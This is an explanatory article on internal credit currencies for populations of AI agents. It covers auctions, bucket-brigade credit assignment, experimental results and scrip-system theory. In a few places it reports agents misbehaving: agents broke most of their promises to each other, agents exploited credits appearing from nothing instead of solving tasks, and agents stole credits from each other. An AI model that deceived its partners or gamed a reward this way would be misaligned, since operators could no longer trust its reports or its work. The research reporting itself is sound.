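# Internal currencies and credit for populations of AI agents

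## What an internal currency for AI agents is and why one is used

An internal currency is money that one organisation issues and accepts only inside its own system. Economists call it scrip. Mining companies once paid wages in it, players of online games buy swords and land with it, and computing centres have used it to share out machine time. Someone who runs many AI agents can issue one too. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues study such agents as market participants and list sending and receiving money among the agents' abilities. The currency's units are credits, which agents can earn, bid, pay and lend.

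Suppose a software company runs two agents, one that writes code and one that tests it. The company is the operator, which means it runs the system, issues the credits and sets the rules. It records every balance and transfer in a ledger and starts each agent with 100 credits. A user reports a bug, and the operator offers 60 credits for a fix that passes its checks. The coding agent spends 10 credits on computing time and pays the testing agent 15 to try out the patch. The testing agent spends 5 on computing time. The patch passes, so the operator pays the coding agent the 60 credits. The coding agent ends with 135 credits and the testing agent with 110.

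The two agents held 200 credits at the start and hold 245 now. The operator created the 60-credit reward from nothing, so the rule behind it is a faucet. It cancelled the 15 credits it collected for computing time, so that charge is a sink. The payment from coder to tester did not change the total. In *EpochX* (2026), a design for a marketplace where people and agents take on each other's tasks, whoever posts a task locks some of their own credits to it, so the reward moves existing credits instead of creating new ones. The agent that claims the task can pass part of the reward on to helpers, and the system releases credits only for work that passes verification.

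Credits are different from language-model tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes and that suppliers bill for. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) describes a system that keeps the two separate. After each model call, a single database transaction logs the token count and the cost in dollars, converts that cost to credits at the current rate, and deducts the credits from the user's balance. The operator can change the rate at any time.

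Internal currencies differ from cryptocurrencies in who controls the ledger. *ClawCoin* (2026) proposes a cryptocurrency that agents could use among themselves, with its value tied to the price of model tokens so that a given balance always buys about the same amount of computing. Its users would share a ledger that no single operator runs. The operator of an internal currency can freeze an account, reverse a payment or quickly rewrite the payout rules, and much of the hope that people can oversee such a system depends on that power. Credits in an internal currency are units that an agent owns, not loans, so an agent with 40 credits owes nothing.

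### Rationing, credit assignment and motivation

Rationing is operators' oldest use of internal money. In 1968 Ivan Sutherland described an auction for time on a PDP-1, an early computer at Harvard. Users received different amounts of money according to the importance of their projects and bid on paper for particular blocks of time. A higher bid displaced a lower one, and the loser could look for a cheaper block at a less popular hour. Users could not trade their money with each other or lower a bid after making it. *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (Ygge and Akkermans, 2011) recounts that they learned how to bid over time.

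*Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* argues that users who set their own priority will always ask for the highest, while an administrator who sets it for them works slowly and makes mistakes. With a limited budget of internal currency, a user who claims urgency for one request has less to spend on others. Levinthal (1974), in *Allocation of SUMEX Computer Resources*, a memo to colleagues at Stanford, instead proposed a few classes of users "as an alternative to use of a 'currency'", with the top class small enough that its own use could not overload the machine. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, report that early research on pricing computer time soon faded. The schemes were complicated, and most users were cooperative people on a machine with one owner, so prices gained them little.

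That history is a reason for caution when one operator owns all the agents. Prices are more useful when there are several resources to trade off. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2025) describes a design older than the paper's date, in which teams bid, perhaps weekly, for quotas of processing, memory and disk across many clusters. Minimum prices depend on how heavily each cluster is in use. When one resource is much cheaper than another, a team has a reason to rework its software to use more of the cheaper one, a reason that a priority class would not provide.

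*Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) describes a market inside a computer, where programs pay for their own processor time and storage, charge other programs for services, and pass their costs along until the final user pays for everything. If that user also owns the machine, the money returns to them, and the benefit comes from the prices, which guide choices such as whether to store a result or compute it again. A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering* (Drexler and Miller, 1988), designs the auction for processor time. Programs would also pay rent for memory, and the system would evict any that could not pay.

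Credits can also help with credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions deserve reward for a later result. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that answers a user with help from a second agent, which relied on a third, which relied on a fourth. The user sees only the first, but payments back along the chain can reward the others, provided that each buyer can judge what it bought. Miller and Drexler quote the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 whether a program that wins a game after a million decisions should give each decision a millionth of the reward, and thought that learning this way would take fantastically long. Miller and Drexler suggested that programs about to work together negotiate beforehand how to split profit and risk. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a recent system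 from Harvard's Kempner Institute that uses virtual money to assign credit among agents that bid for the right to act.

Motivating agents is the use of an internal currency that most people think of first, and it has the weakest basis. Miller and Drexler rejected it, writing that "the goal is not to make software sweat" but to guide its choices. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) takes the other side and proposes giving each agent a base budget for its task, a bonus for verified results, and a reserve that it receives only if it stays in service for a minimum number of reviews. Whether a deferred bonus can influence an agent depends on whether its training or instructions make it give weight to future rewards.

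The best evidence on this comes from Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*. They set up small worlds of six agents, each with 38 units of "energy". An agent used 3 units a day plus 0.08 for every model call, and dropped out at zero. It could earn 14, 22 or 34 units by solving a computer-security puzzle that an automatic checker verified. In four of these worlds, balances stayed visible and transferable, but an agent at zero carried on as before. Transfers between agents fell to 1, compared with 41 in the matched worlds where agents dropped out at zero. Deleting the instruction to survive changed little.

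So the balances mattered because they limited what an agent could do next. The drop is hard to interpret, though, because many transfers had rescued agents that were about to run out of credits, and agents don't need rescuing when running out is harmless. Agents in those worlds also kept competing for tasks even though the pay no longer bought anything. An operator should probably expect credits to influence agents through what they buy, and should not count on a rising balance alone to motivate them.

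### Whether capable agents need money at all

The textbook case for money is that barter requires a double coincidence of wants. A farmer with apples who wants a chicken must find someone who has a chicken and wants apples. Money removes the second condition. But AI agents can search and negotiate around the clock at little cost, so perhaps they could find the chains of swaps that people miss.

Imas and Krishnan tested this with language-model agents. Each agent started with its own good and had to obtain a different one. Agents took one action per round, and an agent succeeded if it ended up with its target good. Under pure barter, pairs of agents did fine, but with 8 to 12 agents the success rate was below half.

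Imas and Krishnan attribute this to the number of possible deals, which for two-way trades grows with the square of the number of agents. But 8 agents make only 28 pairs and 12 make only 66, which a computer can handle easily. The scarcity of direct swaps seems a better explanation. If wants are random, an agent that finds someone holding the good it needs will have what that holder wants only about one time in seven among 8 agents, and one time in eleven among 12. The other agents have to accept a good they have no use for and trade it on.

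The researchers then added help in stages. A central planner helped slightly. Next they let agents issue IOUs, promises to deliver something later, which in principle could have circulated as money. The IOUs allowed a few more trades, but the improvement did not scale, and they never became a currency. QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents* defines a medium of exchange as a good that traders accept because they can pass it along later. The agents did not treat IOUs that way, even though the same models, in conversation, identified money as the sensible solution. Finally, Imas and Krishnan built an exchange with money, where agents posted bids and offers. Every trade succeeded, and the work grew only in proportion to the number of agents. In a run with 8 agents, the exchange handled 23 incoming and 23 outgoing messages.

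The result is striking, but the setting was very simple. Prices stayed fixed in that 8-agent run, so it did not test whether agents can discover prices, and the exchange had no cash shortages or breakdowns. The last stage also introduced a currency, posted prices and a central clearing point together, so it is hard to say which of them produced the result. The planner's poor performance is even more surprising, because a few lines of ordinary code solve the whole problem if exactly one agent wants each good. The code gives an agent the good it wants, moves to the agent who just lost that good, and repeats until the chain closes. The experiment only showed that planning failed with those models under those rules, and stronger models may well do better. It is good evidence that agents will not reliably invent money when they need it, but weak evidence that nothing else could coordinate them.

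A firmer argument for money is that it reduces the number of markets needed, however capable the AI agents are. *Money as Minimal Complexity* (2015) compares possible mechanisms for exchanging goods and proves that, under four natural conditions and with enough goods, the simplest is a star, with one central good that trades against all the others. Direct trade among 12 goods needs 66 separate markets, while trade through a currency needs 12.

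Starting an economy takes more than a ledger and a payment function. Zhang and Shang also ran a world with balances, daily charges, elections and voluntary transfers, but no paid work. The agents exchanged 83 messages but made no transfers. In 12 worlds with paid tasks, agents made 86 transfers, though two of those worlds had none.

A comparison by Ygge and Akkermans suggests that a market does not necessarily outperform central control. They studied a published market system for cooling a 100-room office building, which its designers had reported to outperform conventional controllers. They traced its advantage to information: the agents in the market knew the state of the whole building, while each conventional controller knew only one office. A conventional scheme with the same information did much better than the market. Ygge and Akkermans then designed their own market, which matched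 the well-informed controller even though each agent used only local data. These results suggest that a currency may be more useful to an operator whose information is scattered among its agents than to one who can already see everything it needs. Miller and Drexler expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade" because bookkeeping and negotiation use resources, and for small enough transactions they use more than good prices can save. This is also why firms direct their staff instead of holding internal auctions.

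### How such an economy begins and how far it is sealed

Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by origin, which is whether someone builds the economy intentionally or it emerges spontaneously as many people put agents to work, and by permeability, which is how easily value and shocks pass between it and the human economy. A closed test environment is intentional and nearly impermeable. By default, they expect a vast agent economy to emerge accidentally and be permeable, which in practice would just mean AI agents taking part in the existing economy. They also allow that some separation could arise without design, for instance if people and agents find it awkward to transact with each other.

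They worry about contagion in permeable economies, where problems among agents could spread to everyone else. In the "flash crash" of 2010, share prices collapsed, and many researchers blame automated traders reacting to each other faster than people could step in. A special currency for agents could put a partial barrier between such fast trading and everyone else's money. A full barrier would make the agent economy useless, because nothing its agents made could reach anyone outside it.

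An operator's internal currency is intentional by definition, so the remaining choice is how permeable it is to the outside economy. It is always somewhat permeable, because credits buy computing time that the operator pays for in real money, and the agents' work goes to real users. A breakdown in the internal economy can therefore raise the operator's bills and damage its products even if credits can't be exchanged for money. Making credits convertible into real money makes the currency much more permeable.

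### People, token holders and agents as evidence

Most of the evidence on internal currencies comes from people. Many players of online games have earned and spent virtual money, but they play for fun and can leave when they stop enjoying it. Holders of crypto tokens often buy them hoping to sell at a higher price, so their behaviour depends on an outside market, which a closed currency lacks. Users of computing markets are more like agents because they spend scrip on the same resources that agents need, but the evidence on them is also thin. Shneidman and colleagues note that earlier computing markets never had real field tests and often created their shortages artificially. They also list problems with virtual currencies: heavy users run out of credits, people hoard credits or leave with them, and newcomers' starting balances cause inflation.

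Some of this carries over to agents directly because it is arithmetic. If an operator creates more credits than it removes, the total grows, whoever holds them. How holders respond does not carry over as directly. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that language models, which have been trained on economics textbooks, often choose like the rational agents in those textbooks and sometimes show human biases as well. They still advise against treating agents as equivalent to people, because developers cannot be sure what a trained model is optimising, and small differences between people and agents can grow large once many agents interact.

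Hadfield and Koh point out that prices stay informative despite buyers' mistakes only if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and cancel out. This matters for an internal currency because copies of one model, unlike a crowd of people, may all make the same mistake. In *Economy of Minds*, the technical account of the Kempner Institute's system, all agents share one underlying model and differ only in their prompts.

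Experiments on agents themselves avoid the problem of analogy, but most are small or short. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), which has 100 agents sustain an economy over weeks, argues that earlier studies usually tested a single decision or narrow mechanism. The two earlier simulations closest to a whole economy did not conserve money in each transaction, so researchers could not trace changes in wealth to the payments that caused them. Agents' own accounts of their dealings cannot replace such records. In the four worlds where Zhang and Shang made energy meaningless, agents promised each other access to tasks 36 times, but the event log records delivery on only 9 of those promises.

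## How payments between agents reward the steps that led to a result

When several AI agents work on a task in turn, the operator often sees only whether the final result is good. The operator can reward the last agent, but an earlier one may have done most of the useful work. The bucket brigade is an auction rule that lets the agents reward each other. At each step, agents bid for the right to work on the task next. The highest bidder pays its bid to the agent that worked on the task before it, does its step, and receives the winning bid from the next auction. The first winner has no predecessor, so it pays the operator's account, known as the house. The last winner collects the task reward.

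Suppose a research question passes through three agents. A searcher bids 2 and finds documents, an analyst bids 5 and extracts the facts, and a writer bids 8 and writes the answer. The operator pays 10 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain if the answer is right | Gain if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 2 to the house | 5 from the analyst | 3 | 3 |
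| Analyst | 5 to the searcher | 8 from the writer | 3 | 3 |
| Writer | 8 to the analyst | 10 or 0 from the operator | 2 | −8 |

An agent's gain is any reward it collects, plus the next winning bid, minus its own bid. The payments between agents cancel over the whole chain, so together the agents gain the reward minus the first bid, which here is 8. The analyst's bid of 5 is the only judgement anyone makes about the documents, so nobody has to calculate how much of the answer was due to them.

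If the answer is wrong, the writer bears the entire loss. Of the 8 credits it paid, the other two agents gain 3 each and the house gets 2. That seems unfair if the documents were bad, but the writer could have looked at the facts before bidding and offered less. If it couldn't tell that they were bad, prices take several runs to correct. The writer might offer only 1 for similar material next time. The analyst then pays 5, receives 1 and loses 4. The searcher loses nothing until the analyst lowers its bid as well. In a chain of 20 agents, 19 prices have to fall in turn before the first agent loses anything for a bad step.

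### Conservation and ownership

The computer scientist John Holland published the bucket brigade in 1985. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber describe how it worked in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. Holland's agents were simple rules called classifiers, each with a condition and a message to post when that condition held. Each classifier had a "strength", which served as its balance and determined its bid. The highest bidders posted their messages and paid the classifiers whose messages had set up the conditions one step earlier. New classifiers replaced bankrupt ones.

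Holland's system had no rule to conserve credits, so they could appear from nothing. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 designs added such a rule, under which the total could change only when a reward came in from outside or when agents consumed something. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) notes that he also let agents set their own bids. But Kwee and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, report that agents in one of these designs could still steal credits from each other and use them in ways that didn't help the system.

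Eric Baum's Hayek machine added property rights. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* argues that its prices would become estimates of future reward, and that a new agent could enter only if it was expected to do better than its direct competitors. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) gives three conditions for this kind of result: everything has an owner, all trades are voluntary, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. Under these conditions, if agents make only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn credits only by increasing what the whole system earns from outside.

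The Hayek machine satisfies the ownership condition by auctioning the entire task to one agent at a time. Only the owner can act on the task, sell it or collect a reward for it. An owner that doesn't want to sell can outbid everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

In Holland's system, by contrast, many classifiers were active at once and usually shared the reward. A classifier could profit just by being active when the reward arrived, even if its action was harmful. If an operator split the payment for a software fix equally among all the agents that touched the code, agents would likewise profit from making pointless edits.

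Baum and Durdanovic tested their conditions on a puzzle in which a program must copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks between other stacks. Their agents began as random computer code. An agent could bid no more than its balance. Rich agents created mutated copies of themselves, gave them starting capital and took a share of their profits, typically a tenth. Agents also paid a small tax on the computation they used, and the system removed any agent whose balance fell below its starting capital. The population learned to solve almost all puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods could solve puzzles with stacks of at most 8 blocks.

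The researchers then deliberately broke the payment rules, which produced unusually direct evidence that the details of those rules matter. When credits could appear from nothing, agents learned to exploit that and left the hard puzzles unsolved. When the computation tax drained credits too quickly, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents. In another test, the researchers changed only the auction, replacing it with a lottery in which a higher bid improved an agent's chances but didn't guarantee a win. Other researchers had recommended this method, but with it the system never got past six blocks.

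Even the right rules don't guarantee a stable economy. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version of the Hayek machine with some simplifications and concluded that "making Hayek stable still seems to remain an art." Their program typically got stuck at stacks of five. When they gave it five agents that Baum and Durdanovic had reported could solve the puzzle at any height, it reached stacks of 30 within 1,000 puzzles, so it could run a good team that it couldn't find on its own. Progress also slowed when they let agents create exact copies of themselves, probably because each newcomer automatically outbid the working team.

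In another experiment, on a small maze, every agent's bid converged to 100, the size of the reward. An agent that buys and sells at 100 makes no profit, yet balances in the published solutions ranged from about 104 to 951. Those differences came from earlier profits, so a high balance is a poor guide to how much an agent contributes now.

*Economy of Minds* credits Baum's *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999) with the finding that adaptive bids can also cause bubbles. An agent's bid depends on what it expects the next agent to pay, which depends in turn on the bid after that. If agents raise their bids whenever they resell at a profit, prices can climb while the reward stays the same. An analyst might pay 9 for documents because writers have been paying 12 for facts, and writers might pay 12 because a proofreader has been paying 14 for drafts. Everyone profits except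 the proofreader, who collects the reward of 10 and loses 4 each time. When the proofreader runs out of credits, the price of drafts collapses, followed by the prices of facts and documents. The Hayek machine's limit on bids restricts the size of a bubble but can't prevent one.

### Fixed bids, rent and bankruptcy

The system in *Economy of Minds* avoids such bubbles by keeping each agent's bid fixed. Each agent has one prompt that determines whether it is eligible to act in the current situation and another that guides its action. The highest eligible bidder acts, pays its bid *b* to the previous winner, as in the bucket brigade, and receives any immediate reward *r*, so its wealth changes by −*b* + *r*.

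The first time a new agent is eligible, the system sets its bid by adding a small random premium to the highest competing bid. The newcomer therefore always wins its first auction and gets at least one trial. Its bid then stays fixed. In tests, this fixed entry bid worked better than bids written by the language model, a single bid shared by all agents, or bids proportional to wealth, as in Holland's system.

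Each agent periodically pays rent, which gradually removes agents that never win anything. An agent whose balance runs out is bankrupt and leaves the population. To replace it, the system either copies a rich agent's prompt with small changes, which the paper calls exploitation, or rewrites a failed agent's prompt to correct what went wrong, which the paper calls exploration.

Unlike a plain bucket brigade, the training procedure removes any agent that goes bankrupt during a task, restores the other agents' balances to what they were before the task, and runs the task again. In the earlier example, a writer that held 8 credits or fewer would go bankrupt after a wrong answer, and the searcher and analyst would lose their gains of 3. Restoring the balances prevents agents from profiting by selling bad work to a buyer that is about to go bankrupt.

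Although no agent changes its bid, the surviving bids should approach the value of acting. Suppose that taking over a task at some stage is worth 8 credits on average, counting both reward and resale. An agent that bids 9 loses 1 credit per win and eventually goes bankrupt. One that bids 6 makes a profit, so the system tends to copy it, and the copy enters slightly above 6 and takes over its wins. Bids keep rising this way until there is no profit left for another entrant. The paper's theorem states that the highest surviving bid, β, satisfies

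*V\** − ε ≤ β ≤ *V\**

where *V\** is the value of acting to the best possible agent and ε is the largest entry premium. With a value of 8 and a premium of at most 0.5, the highest surviving bid ends up between 7.5 and 8.

The proof assumes that the same situation keeps recurring, that the system always has some chance of creating a nearly ideal agent when bids are too low, and that payoffs in each situation follow a fixed distribution. The last assumption is hard to satisfy because an agent's payoff includes the next agent's bid, which changes whenever the system replaces that next agent. Prices can settle first at the last step, where the payoff is the reward itself, and only then at earlier steps. Most of the experiments used 30 to 100 training tasks, which is probably too few for prices to settle along a long chain. The theorem also treats agents individually, but a cartel can survive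 if its members break even as a group.

The researchers tested the system on five kinds of task. They limited each agent in the economy to one role, one tool or short outputs, and compared the population with "complete" agents that could do the whole task.

| Task | Economy, average | Economy, best | Complete agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, % correct | 43.9 | 57.0 | 51.9 |
| Financial research, % correct | 52.5 | 65.0 | 45.0 |
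| Scientific research, % correct | 8.5 | 20.0 | 1.8 average, 5.0 best |
| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | – | 43.1 |
| Cost of moving data between clouds (lower is better) | 673 | 657 | 930 |

The paper's headline result in mathematics, a rise from 15.9% to 57.0%, comes from its best run. That run beat the complete agent, but the average run scored 8 points below it. The improvement over the starting population is still large, especially for agents limited to between 64 and 256 tokens per turn. In financial research, the average lead over the complete agent was one and a half questions on a test of only 20.

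In chip design, an established method without language models scored 80.2. A single language-model agent had already lowered that to 43.1, so the economy accounts for only a small part of the total improvement. The data-transfer result is the most convincing of the five. The economy reached a much lower cost in 30 episodes than the rival coding agent did in 300 iterations. Running several agents repeatedly without selection between runs never brought the cost below 999.

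Accuracy in the mathematics task depended on the size of the rent and rewards. Rent ten times higher reduced average accuracy from 43.9% to 41.8%. Cutting rewards to a fifth reduced it to 39.0%, and quadrupling them reduced it to 40.9%. The best run's accuracy fell further, from 57.0% to between 44.0% and 47.0%. On this evidence, an operator who got the amounts wrong by a factor of four or ten would lose some performance, but the system would still work.

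Replacing agents mattered more than the auction did. In financial research, average accuracy fell from 52.5% to 26.0% without exploration and to 33.5% without exploitation, but only to 48.0% without auctions. Credits seem to have been useful mainly as a record of which agents to copy and which to remove. During testing, the trained agents made no payments, and their frozen bids only determined which agent acted next. An operator who wanted credits only for selecting agents could run the ledger during training and turn it off afterward.

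### What the winner should pay

In the basic bucket brigade, the winner pays its own bid, as in a first-price auction. An agent that bids the full value of a step makes no profit, so it has a reason to bid less. In a second-price (Vickrey) auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. An agent can then safely bid the full value, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays.

Second-price auctions cause a problem in a chain, because each payment is also the previous agent's income. The operator has to decide whether the seller receives the highest bid or the amount the buyer actually paid. Suppose the two highest bids are 8 and 6:

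| Rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Operator adds | If there is only one bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 8 | 8 | 0 | It lowers its bid towards 0 |
| Second-price | 6 | 8 | 2 | It pays 0 and the operator funds the seller's 8 |
| Credit-conserving second-price | 6 | 6 | 0 | It pays 0 and the seller receives 0 |

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a chain of second-price auctions can produce the best overall sequence of actions. In their proof, each agent bids the total future reward the group can expect if that agent acts now and the best agents act afterwards. These bids form a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can gain by changing only its own bid. Chang and colleagues knew of no earlier proof that the bidding schemes of Holland, Schmidhuber or Baum led to the best result for the group.

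Their solution includes at least two copies of every agent. Without copies, a buyer could bid 100 against a rival's 6 and pay only 6, while the seller received 100. The seller's step would then look far more valuable than it was, and agents earlier in the chain would bid more to reach it, creating a bubble paid for by the operator. Two identical agents value a step equally and make the same bid, so the top two bids are equal and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

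Copies also help rule out bad equilibria. Suppose a step is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to win, so neither has a reason to change its bid, and the worse agent keeps winning.

Chang and colleagues tested the rules in a corridor where agents could move left or right and earned a reward of 0.8 at the right-hand end. Without copies, bids under the first-price and credit-conserving rules fell close to zero, so agents earned almost nothing for the early steps. Under the ordinary second-price rule, the agent for moving left outbid the agent for moving right. This happened even with copies, whose bids varied randomly and so did not match exactly. Combining copies with the credit-conserving rule produced the bids closest to the true values and the fastest learning.

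Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, apply these ideas to language-model agents but object to making an agent bid against a copy of itself. If a step is worth 8 to an agent and its copy also bids 8, the winner pays 8 and gains nothing. An independent business wouldn't risk its money for zero expected profit, let alone create a copy of its own agent to compete with. The objection is weaker when one operator owns all the agents, since it can make them take part. But an agent that makes no profit can't pay rent, so under the rent rule of *Economy of Minds*, perfect copies would eventually bankrupt even the best agents.

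The opposite extreme, a single buyer at each step, is worse. If only one writer wants the analyst's facts, the writer can offer 1 instead of 8, and the analyst loses 4 on facts it spent 5 to produce. Gemp and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated agents that earned $1 for translating a text from one language to another. Translating from French to English directly cost $0.50, while going through Spanish cost $0.02. With one agent on each route, lone buyers paid almost nothing under the first-price and credit-conserving rules, so their suppliers couldn't cover their computing costs and went bankrupt. Each bankruptcy removed a buyer from an earlier stage, which left other buyers there without competition, and the failure spread backwards until nothing worked. The ordinary second-price rule kept sellers in business, but the operator once had to add $0.88 to a single payment.

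Competition solved this when Gemp and colleagues put several agents on each route, with costs up to 50% above or below the standard cost. Two agents per route were enough for two of the four bidding methods, and four per route were enough for all of them. They used the first-price rule in their later experiments because it needs no subsidy and passes more of the value back than the credit-conserving rule does. The lesson for an operator is to have at least a few differing agents able to do each step, including rare steps.

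In those experiments, language models did the work, and a small neural network in each agent chose its bids. The network learned what a step was worth from the agent's past income and costs, and how far below that value to bid. The news task required agents to buy facts from four collections of documents, and HotpotQA required them to combine facts from several paragraphs. The single agents in the comparison searched for the same information themselves.

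| Task and method | Success rate | Cost per task, cents |
|---|---|---|
| News: market of small-model agents | 73.4% | 0.102 |
| News: single agent, same small model | 48.4% | 0.035 |
| News: single agent, larger model | 78.8% | 1.060 |
| HotpotQA: market of small-model agents | 85.0% | 0.344 |
| HotpotQA: single agent, same small model | 84.8% | 0.042 |
| HotpotQA: single agent, larger model | 91.2% | 1.677 |

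On the news task, the market nearly matched the larger model at a tenth of the cost. On HotpotQA, it cost eight times as much as the single small-model agent and was no more accurate.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement on news came from prices. At every step, a central language model called the assessor rated from 0 to 10 how useful each agent would be, and the bidding networks used these ratings. Its instructions for the news task were to rate the answer-writing agent 0 or 1 until the necessary facts had arrived. The assessor was therefore doing much of the planning that a market is supposed to make unnecessary, and the single agents had no such help. It accounted for almost half of the market's cost on news and about 94% on HotpotQA.

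The method for learning bids also mattered a lot. The figures in the table come from mirror descent, which here lowers an agent's bid slightly after a win and raises it after a loss. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, success fell to 40.0% on news and 58.0% on HotpotQA, well below the single small-model agent on both. PPO compared each result with the agent's average past profit. As competition increased and profits shrank, even a higher bid that won earned less than that average, so the agents learned to bid too little.

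A mathematics experiment gives a cleaner comparison with central control. Agents bid to check or improve a solution, while a "submitter" bid to hand it in unchanged, and work stopped when the submitter won. The market solved 74.8% of the problems with 0.28 rounds of improvement per problem, compared with 72.6% and 0.24 rounds when a language model decided when to stop. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it shows that prices are useful for deciding when more work is no longer worthwhile.

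These chains allow only one agent to work at a time, so they don't show how to divide a reward among agents working in parallel. Gemp and colleagues also left malicious bidding and collusion for future work.

### Whether agents know their own odds and costs

The systems above get their bids from elimination or from training on many past results. An operator could instead ask each agent what it would charge, but this works only if agents can predict how likely they are to succeed and how much computing they will use. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested six language models on 93 real software-repair tasks. Each model read a task and estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt and the number of tokens it would need. The researchers compared these estimates with actual runs.

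Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each solved 80.6% of tasks, but their average forecasts of success were 92.9%, 76.5% and 63.2% respectively. Of the six models, only the two Claude models gave forecasts that were more accurate than assuming the average success rate for every task. Estimates of token use were much worse. Gemini estimated about 1,800 tokens and used about 56,000. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer, but still used 2.4 times its estimate.

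Fradkin and Krishnan then worked out how such errors would affect an auction. Here the operator buys work, so a model quotes the payment it would need and wins if its quote is below a randomly drawn limit between $0 and $1. Failure costs the model $2. If its chance of success is *p*, the quote at which it breaks even is

quote = (computing cost + 2 × (1 − *p*)) / *p*

At GPT-5.2's average stated chance of success, the risk of failure alone raises the quote to $1.16, above the highest possible limit. The figure would have been $0.48 at GPT-5.2's actual success rate, and it is $0.15 at Gemini's stated chance. So although the three models had equal success rates, Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions, Claude Opus 4.5 won 28.2% and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%.

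Gemini also made the most profit, about $0.30 per task, compared with less than $0.01 for GPT-5.2. Overconfidence was profitable because the models could do most of the tasks. It would be expensive on harder tasks, where an overconfident agent would win many jobs and fail at them. Newer models have replaced all six, so these particular errors may be out of date. But for any model, the formula turns a modest error in stated odds into a large error in who gets the work.

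Models forecast their success more accurately when they were told their own record on the other tasks, including their success rate and how over- or underconfident they had been. The average gap between stated and actual success rates fell from about 11 to 6 percentage points. Average profit didn't improve, going from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. Even an accurate overall success rate of 80% doesn't identify which 20% of tasks a model will fail, and choosing the right agent for each task depends on that.

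Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a live market in which the six models bid for 50 of the tasks, each worth 90 internal credits to the operator. The market solved 29, and GPT-5.2 working alone in the same setup solved 24. To test whether the bidding caused the improvement, they replaced it with a single language model that assigned the tasks to the same six models. This version solved 27, and a second run of the market solved 23. Using several different models probably helped more than the auction did, but the two market runs differed by six tasks, so none of these gaps is reliable.

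In Fradkin and Krishnan's theoretical model, bidding helps when an agent knows something about its fit for a particular task that the operator doesn't. If the agent's estimate is only a noisy version of the operator's records, the operator may as well use the records. They suggest combining bids with records by weighting each agent's price by how accurate its past forecasts were and how often its work passed verification. An operator with a complete ledger already has most of the data to do this.

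## How a fixed supply of credits circulates and why trade can stop

A payment between two agents leaves the total number of credits unchanged, so one agent can earn only when another spends. If many agents try to save at the same time, all of them find it harder to earn. Trade can then stop even though every agent still wants work done and can do work for others.

The standard example is a babysitting co-op on Capitol Hill in Washington. Sweeney and Sweeney (1977) described it in *Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis*, and the economist Paul Krugman later made it famous. About 150 couples looked after each other's children and paid in coupons, each worth half an hour of babysitting. Many couples wanted a reserve of coupons, so they went out less and looked for more babysitting. But a couple could earn coupons only when another couple went out, so as they all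 tried to save more, everyone had fewer chances to earn. A rule requiring members to go out a certain number of times didn't help.

The co-op then issued more coupons. Couples with a comfortable reserve went out again, which let others earn coupons by babysitting. But the co-op kept issuing coupons until most couples had all they expected to need. Few of them wanted to give up an evening for another coupon, so couples who wanted to go out couldn't find a sitter.

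There was little babysitting in both crises, but they need opposite remedies. An operator can tell them apart by checking whether buyers or sellers are missing. There are too few credits if agents offer work that nobody has the credits to buy, and probably too many if agents with credits request work and nobody volunteers.

### Why agents stop working above a certain balance

*Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) turns the story into a model that shows how many credits a system needs. In each round, one randomly chosen agent wants a job done, such as sending it a file. Some of the other agents can do the job, and each of these decides whether to volunteer. The system picks one volunteer at random. The requester pays the worker a fixed price of 1 credit and gets a benefit *γ*, while the worker bears a smaller cost *α*. If the requester has no credits or nobody volunteers,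 the job doesn't get done.

Agents in this model want credits only for the jobs they can buy. An agent with no credits has a strong reason to earn one, because it can spend it on its next request. For an agent with ten credits, an eleventh makes a difference only after it has used up the other ten, which may take a long time. The agent therefore works only up to a threshold balance *k*, the largest number for which

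*α* ≤ *γ* × E[*d*^*J*]

Here *J* is the number of rounds before an agent that starts with *k* credits runs out, *d* is the fraction of a benefit's value that remains after waiting one round, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The right-hand side is what the *k*th credit is worth today, which shrinks as *k* grows because the wait gets longer.

The companion paper, *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (2012), proves that an equilibrium exists in which every agent follows a threshold rule. With a large population of patient agents, no agent can do much better by changing its own behaviour, even if it knows everyone else's balance. An operator could therefore set a default threshold for its agents.

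The model also predicts how balances spread out. Suppose that all agents are alike and have a threshold of 4. The formula of Kash and colleagues then gives these shares:

| Average credits per agent | Agents with no credits | Agents at the threshold, unwilling to work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 5% |
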